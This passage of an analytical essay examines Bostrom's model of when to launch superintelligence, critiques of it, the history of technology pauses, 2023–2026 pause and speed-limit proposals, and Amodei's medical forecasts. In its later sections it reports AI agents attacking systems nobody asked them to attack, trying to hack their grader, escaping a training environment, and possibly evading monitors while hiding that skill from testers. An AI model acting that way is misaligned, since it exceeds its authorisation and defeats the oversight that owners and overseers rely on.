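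Simply counting deaths gives a similar answer. A year's delay means 62 million deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as each year removes more than about 0.8 percentage points of risk. If the risk falls by about a tenth each year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk reaches roughly 8 per cent, after eighteen or nineteen years. Bostrom's simplification about death rates therefore roughly halves the wait in this case, but it makes the arithmetic much easier.

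### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3 per cent annually. Life after superintelligence may be better, so he counts it as twice as good. An extra decade may be worth less to someone who already expects centuries than to someone who expects 30 years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with a small bonus for playing. He represents this diminishing value with a standard utility function whose curvature, 0.26, comes from research on how people value length of life.

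| Assumptions | Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | No wait |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | 6.7 years | No wait |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom emphasises that the general pattern survives these changes, which is fair for the middle column. But when safety research is slow, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on assumptions about preferences that people could reasonably dispute.

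A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. If life after superintelligence is no better than life now, impatient people have less reason to risk the years just ahead for years in the distant future. In the middle column, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life afterwards is twice as good, impatient people want the improvement sooner, and the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

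Even an enormous benefit does not always justify an immediate launch. As *q*₁ grows, the risk at which people should stop waiting approaches (*m*₀ + *ρ*)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *k*), where *ρ* is the discount rate. With 3 per cent discounting and risk falling 10 per cent a year, this limit is about 34 per cent. Someone who faces a 50 per cent risk should wait about three and a half years even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, because they can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

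The risk at the best launch date can still be very high. With all three complications included, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date comes when the chance of killing everyone is 20.6 per cent.

People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier date than others, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many policy analysts are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks this weighting would bring the best date forward, but he gives no figures for how far.

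One objection to this is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and they have time to wait. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because old people today are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over were willing to give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

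Bostrom thinks people's wishes for their relatives roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of the old, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote about his four living grandparents.

### Killing 97 per cent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch, rather than the chance that everyone dies. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* illustrated the implication with a hypothetical offer to give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the offer would pass the test, but nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

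The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is worse in one respect. If 3 per cent of people survive for certain, they can have children and rebuild, but if everyone faces a 97 per cent chance of dying together, humanity will probably end.

Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises. It does not account for how the years are distributed, which the later models partly do. He also thought that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. A lottery that gave everyone equal chances would still leave some people dead and others with centuries to live, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes.

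The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 per cent, because life expectancy is then 774 years. The commenter said that killing a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries would also be an atrocity.

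Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker when applied to the launch itself. A developer who switches on a machine with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone is imposing a risk, whereas a government that declines to stop AI research may be allowing one. His point about inequality is stronger, because a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together treats them all alike. This makes the gamble fairer than the massacre, but it is no reason to think the risk is worth taking.

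### Future generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the choice of moral view had determined the answer in advance. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compared the person-affecting view, in the form Bostrom used, to the outlook of a sociopath who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom he kills to avoid it. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

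Bostrom had already told another critic that he wouldn't defend the view as correct, all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible position. He answered Habryka that philosophers often work out what a single theory implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors.

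Habryka accepted that people care more about the living than about future people, but argued that this is very different from not minding if there are no future people. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive would live happily. Another commenter disputed how strong this concern is, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

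A little concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter took the basic timing model with a 20 per cent risk of extinction that falls by 10 per cent a year. People who care only about themselves would do best to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and could still expect to live for 1,008. By the model's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 to about 6 per cent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years, including those where he recommends launching immediately.

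This is possible because, in the selfish calculation, dates close to the best one are almost as good. A person can therefore accept most of Bostrom's assumptions, care only a little about posterity, and favor a very different policy.

Economists and philosophers usually give future people full weight in this problem. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought selfish actors should accept more. In Bostrom's summary of that model, the best time to launch is when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as other dangers are accumulating. If those dangers had, say, a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and AI risk fell by about a tenth a year, humanity should wait until that risk was about 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this would take almost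 forty years. The wait is so much longer because, on the impersonal view, ordinary deaths are almost no reason to launch sooner.

### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI and calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he would instead ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes what he considers the most momentous action in history.

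He also doubts that the model captures what people want. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Telling them that they were confused about their own preferences would be paternalism, and he rejects paternalism that risks everyone's life. His prediction is only a guess, though a plausible one, and people might answer differently if they believed they could really have centuries of good health.

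Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar complaint on LessWrong. He pointed out that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense, and that the calculation leaves most of this out. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the risks could inform whoever decides about AI, just as it can help a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. He expected the decision about AI to come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and thought the useful question was how people might nudge those processes.

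This answers the charge that analysing a choice means making it for others, but it does not supply the missing consent. A surgeon has one patient, who can weigh his own illness against the danger of the operation, whereas a superintelligence would affect billions of people at once. Consent is even harder to obtain because, by Bostrom's account, a sick 85-year-old and a healthy child should want different launch dates.

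Kulveit and Häggström feared that readers would take the paper as support for acceleration, and that its defenders could then fall back on the modest claim that it only explores one moral view. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". He states in the paper that it supports no specific policy. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without repeating that this applies only on a person-affecting view, so some of the misreading would be his fault.

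### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

For readers who want a practical summary, Bostrom offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities broadly at or above human level, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The advice rests on a version of the model in which safety research does not proceed at a constant speed. Bostrom supposes that researchers make moderate progress before AGI exists, because they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes the following rates:

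| Period after AGI becomes available | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | 2% |

At these rates the risk nearly halves in the first sixteen months, and then progress slows sharply. Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, each with seven levels of initial risk. Of the 44 cases in which any pause is worthwhile, 32 have a best pause of exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumed progress would slow. The recommended pause is therefore short largely because of his guess about how long rapid progress would last, for which he gives reasons but no data.

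Speeding up the stage before AGI also raises the risk at launch. In one scenario AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and research before AGI reduces it by 5 per cent a year. If developers could choose, their best option in the model would be to build AGI immediately, pause for sixteen months and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. The risk at launch would then be about 26 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent if they let the five years pass and took the same pause. The extra six percentage points amount to some 470 million expected deaths, while five years of ordinary deaths come to about 310 million. Hurrying is still the better choice in the model because the calculation assumes a higher death rate and also counts the benefit of reaching the better life sooner.

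The case for a pause is stronger if developers can learn from it. Bostrom adds a series of tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The tests can separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Developers who use tests should not fix a launch date in advance, and the tests are useful only if a bad result can stop the launch.

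Death rates might also change during the pause. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise them quickly, for instance through new biological weapons, than to lower them quickly, because new treatments need trials and must then reach billions of people. But if medicine cured ageing without superintelligence, it would make sense to wait much longer. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom calculates what would follow from such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is.

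Others asked why he had ignored the preservation of bodies or brains after death. If a later superintelligence could revive the people who died waiting, delay would harm them much less. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods already worked, but very few people use them. In his model, the cryonics research that Leitl and Wakfer wanted in 1996 would also have weakened the case for hurrying.

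### How a pause could go wrong

The models treat the launch date as something a person could set with a knob. In practice nobody controls it, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include these:

- A pause comes too early, achieves little, and leaves people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Governments write rules that add paperwork without reducing the real dangers.
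- Research continues in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military projects that a national security exemption protects.
- Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
- Enforcing the pause requires a powerful system of control, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- Computers and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
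- Campaigners become violent, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever receives the benefits.

He explains the last of these by comparing humanity to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". Even if no individual procrastinated like this, the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

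Yudkowsky had given Hughes some of the same warnings about cheating in 1998, but he thought they ruled out any slowdown. Bostrom accepts that a well-designed pause could be valuable and that even a failed campaign for one might increase funding for safety. He assigns no probabilities to these harms and does not include them in the calculations. A critical commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that many of them would come from a failed pause rather than a successful one. The commenter argued that a successful international pause would also restrict computers and algorithms, and would end only when the world agreed to end it. This reply addresses the risk of an explosive restart but not the risk of a permanent pause, since the world might never agree.

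The harms also depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and a shift to military work. A global prohibition might prevent that shift, but it would be the hardest to lift, because no country could continue the research.

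Bostrom's preferred option is also the most limited. He estimates that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. That lead might cover the 3.6 months of very rapid progress in his model, but not the following year, in which the risk falls by another quarter. To cover that year as well, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too. He suggests that the United States and China might each suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle.

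## Whether AI development can be slowed, and at what cost

Bostrom's waiting times are useful in practice only if someone can make developers wait. The early argument for haste denied that anyone could; this was its no-safe-slowing premise. Yudkowsky defended the premise in 2000 with his Nonsuppression rule. He applied the rule even to nanotechnology, which he expected to "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war".

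### Four reasons against suppressing a technology

Yudkowsky admitted that Singularitarians had inherited their dislike of regulation from libertarian science fiction, and that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". He gave four reasons for the rule:

1. For everyone who loves one technology and fears another, somebody else feels the reverse. If each tries to stop the other's work, both lose, and people with less foresight take over.
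2. A ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. Refusing to develop nuclear weapons could likewise have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin.
3. Fear of technology spreads. Anyone who campaigned for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a law that covered AI as well.
4. Nobody understands the future well enough to choose what to stop. Nanotechnology research might prove necessary for building AI hardware. Suppressing technologies is "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

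Worries about sabotage and spreading panic gave a few hundred transhumanists a reason not to campaign against one another, but they give a government much less reason to avoid regulation, since it might want to regulate both technologies anyway.

The wartime comparison is also weaker than it looks. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. A country that develops a weapon to stay ahead of its enemies can also help them build it. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949, partly because spies had passed it the American design.

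The argument that nobody could know which technologies to stop also counts against Yudkowsky's own plan for AI to overtake nanotechnology, because deciding what to speed up takes the same foresight.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

Three months after Yudkowsky published the rule, Bill Joy proposed the opposite in *Wired*. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening "to make humans an endangered species". He dated his alarm to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference.

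Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they needed no rare materials or large factories, and their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research that was too dangerous. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Joy argued that because such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, the United States was safer not inventing weapons that its enemies could then copy. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had argued that if a country stopped its research, only its enemies would develop the technology.

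*Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), a rebuttal published that October, called the developments inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Kurzweil thought that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, to the least responsible people. But he accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. His position was therefore closer to Joy's than the word "inevitable" suggests, and it left more room for rules than Nonsuppression did.

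Max More replied for the Extropians with a version of the cost-of-delay premise. He said he too worried about human extinction, but that ageing was already causing it, one person at a time. He could not see how anyone could justify leaving billions of people to die of diseases that the new technologies might cure. This is a serious objection to relinquishing medical research, but it is weaker against Joy's fear of a catastrophe, which would also kill the patients.

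### Two technologies that people did restrain

Joy's own example, the ban on biological weapons, can be used to test the four reasons. President Nixon renounced these weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme's existence in 1992. This strongly supports the warning that bans drive work into secrecy, although the country that cheated was a superpower and not a rogue state.

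On the other hand, the United States did stop making the weapons, and the ban did not spread to the rest of biology. In the following decades companies developed genetically engineered drugs and vaccines, and governments paid for much of the research behind them.

The other case is a pause in genetic engineering research. In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria might cause disease. Researchers broadly complied, and at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to replace the moratorium with rules for containing the experiments. The US authorities issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

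Berg's group overestimated the danger, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can't foresee which technologies are dangerous. But the group only needed to suspect a danger and pause long enough to investigate it, which took less than a year. So although people's inability to foresee danger is a good argument against a permanent ban, it is a much weaker argument against a short pause.

The record supports the fear of secret work, at least where a technology has military value and nobody inspects. It gives some support to the point about foresight and very little to the fears of contagion and mutual sabotage. AI resembles biological weapons more than the experiments of 1974, when Berg was asking a small community of academics to postpone work that was not yet profitable and offered no military advantage.

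### Calls to stop, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, and tens of thousands of people signed. No leading company paused. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and in 2025 he and Soares set out what they wanted instead in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That October the institute published a much shorter statement on superintelligence. The three proposals differ a good deal:

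| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies did not act quickly | At least six months |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, including research that makes AI more powerful or efficient | Governments, under a treaty that they would enforce by military means if necessary | No fixed date |
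| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter "made little sense" and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's model similarly assumes that safety research goes fastest once the real system exists.

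However, governments could have used the time to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress, rather than for experiments. Diplomats and engineers could have begun that work in 2023, however primitive the models were. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed that July, states that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

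Yudkowsky and Soares are the most specific about enforcement. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless international monitors can watch how the chips are used. In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help, and the chip limit is such a rule. It is possible now because AI developers depend on huge collections of specialised chips, whereas the seed AI project that Yudkowsky planned in 2000 to hide offshore needed only a small team and some rented computers.

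The treaty would confirm one of Yudkowsky's old fears, that control of one technology spreads to others. Scientists and ordinary businesses also use the chips, and the restrictions on research would limit what people may publish. Countries that signed would give up some of AI's benefits, let foreign inspectors near commercial and military secrets, and create powers that a future government could abuse. Yudkowsky now accepts these drawbacks because he expects the alternative to kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent could reasonably refuse to accept them.

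The October statement leaves such questions open, which made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. Its conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to apply, because nobody has said how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, which is one of the dangers Bostrom lists for badly designed pauses.

### Rivalry with China

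The most common objection to all three proposals is that China would keep developing AI. Yudkowsky raised the same concern about rogue states, which are far less capable rivals than China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build it first. In a paper on where the US and China might stand in 2028, his company, Anthropic, also argued that democracies must lead, and attributed their advantage in computing power to their own innovation and to US export controls on chips.

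Critics dispute that AI development is a race with a single winner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US policy to a belief that whichever country first reaches something like AGI will win for good, and reports that many in Washington treat the resulting struggle as zero-sum. This belief overlooks the possibility that the US and its rival both lose, since it would matter little which of them built a superintelligence that neither could control.

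How much this matters depends on the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 100, a joint halt at 60, losing at 20 and everyone's death at 0, and that the winner's machine kills everyone with probability *a*.

- If the rival halts, racing on alone is worth 100 × (1 − *a*). This beats the joint halt only if *a* is below 40 per cent.
- If the rival races, halting alone is worth 20 × (1 − *a*). Racing is always better, since it offers the same danger and some chance of winning.

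A government that took the danger seriously enough would keep to an agreement to halt AI development if it could check that its rivals were complying, but it would still refuse to stop alone. One that thought the danger was small would cheat. Rivalry is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but its strength against a joint halt depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe the warnings and whether each can see what the other is doing.

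Supporters of a treaty answer the second question by pointing to how few companies can make advanced chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only one firm, in the Netherlands, can build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2025 that factories outside the United States make 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge semiconductors. Clark (2025) was warning about American dependence, but the concentration of production would also make a treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. The largest AI data centres also use so much electricity that a country would struggle to hide one.

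But Clark also asked Congress in his testimony to close the loopholes through which Chinese organisations had obtained chips, including smuggling through third countries. If organisations can evade export controls, they might also evade a treaty's count of chips. Better algorithms also let developers get the same result from fewer chips each year, so a limit that was safe when the treaty came into force might not be safe five years later. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware.

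Export controls can also make a longer pause possible, because the further ahead American companies are, the longer they can stop without being overtaken. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that would freeze it in second place. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking co-operation with China on safety. He welcomed the hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents, though this is a much smaller step than letting in inspectors.

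### The speed limits proposed in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, who opposes a pause, asked the industry to slow down. He feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

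Amodei thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Even ignoring future generations and assuming superintelligence would prevent every death, the delay would save lives if each year cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

Anthropic has actually offered much less. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of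 its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the new announcement, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he should have said the driver slowed only to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add twelve weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says he needs. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

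On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

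In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. In 1999, Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view, since he would not put human survival ahead of whatever a superintelligence found to be right.

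OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI described the harm to its competitive position as "real". This pause and Anthropic's six weeks refute the claim that nobody can slow AI at all, but they are weak evidence about whether an entire industry would stop for a year.

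### Measuring the limit

The yardstick that OpenAI prefers is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity scores in November and proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. The score reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this made it a much better basis for limits than counting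 computation alone.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his own company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values the score as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site Ifeng summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026):

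- Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of ability, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could make the score worse without making the model any less capable, at almost no cost.
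- A limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of cheating in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives zero probability to any word containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one. The researchers also warn of an "overhang" of better methods that companies keep discovering but are not allowed to use. A thief could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. The researchers still favour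 the limit, because a delay followed by faster progress is harmful only if the later rush outweighs the time gained.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. It compares models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' private models behave in the same way, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, since companies that could not improve the first stage of training would spend more on the second.

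Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, how much it speeds up AI research, and how well it can evade monitoring. Evasion may be the hardest to measure, because a model that was very good at it might also hide that ability from its testers.

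## What AI has done so far for disease and scarcity

Yudkowsky listed the evils that superintelligence would end, but he didn't explain how it would cure a disease. Dario Amodei, who did research in biology before he ran Anthropic, has made the benefit premise much more specific by giving reasons, limits and a timetable, so people can compare his forecast with results.

### A century of biology in ten years

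*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a person does, work alone on a task for weeks, and direct laboratory robots or human staff. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

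Amodei predicted that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. He estimated that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggested to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could work on many at once. He therefore guessed that powerful AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

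His examples are all successful discoveries. To separate skill from luck, one would also have to count the equally talented researchers who spent their careers on ideas that failed.

Amodei rejected the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and in doing so he accepted much of what Max More had argued in 1998. Economists know that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wanted people to ask in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what else the task needs. He listed five limits:

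- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help much.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a powerful AI could do so only slightly better.
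- **People and institutions.** Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and any computation uses some energy.

He expected AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But he thought some waiting would remain, so he was very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year.

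His list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He supported the cancer forecast by pointing out that death rates had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, so ordinary research would eliminate most cancer this century. But at that rate, the death rate would fall by 87 per cent in a hundred years, and a 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years. To meet the forecast, AI would therefore have to improve on the trend as well as compress a century of progress into a shorter time.

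In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel of about 20,000 words, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the first essay as being about the benefits and the second as being about the dangers and how to minimise them. Amodei (2026) asked readers to imagine the country of geniuses appearing in about 2027 with 50 million inhabitants. He still thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. In a passage Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be equally close to building its own successors without human help. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay's remedies more than its warnings.

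The sequel left the medical forecast in place and added a likely starting date. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the predicted century of progress in biology should be complete between 2032 and 2037.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they predict that its transformative effects on the economy will take decades. They distinguish three stages:

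1. Researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models (invention).
2. Companies turn the methods into products (innovation).
3. People and organisations decide to use the products (adoption).

Each stage has its own speed limits, so a better model does not immediately change how a hospital or factory works. Prospect reports two of their examples. Systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often fail when hospitals use them. Self-driving cars took much longer than their makers expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

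The hospital example is a weaker objection to Amodei than it may seem. A hospital has to change how its staff work to use AI for diagnosis, but a doctor can prescribe a pill that AI helped to design without using any AI. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of adopting new treatments, since drugs are slow to develop but generally reach patients once they exist. The delays that matter most for his forecast therefore come before approval.

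In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, researchers at the AI Futures Project argue against the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and against strict speed limits on its progress. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

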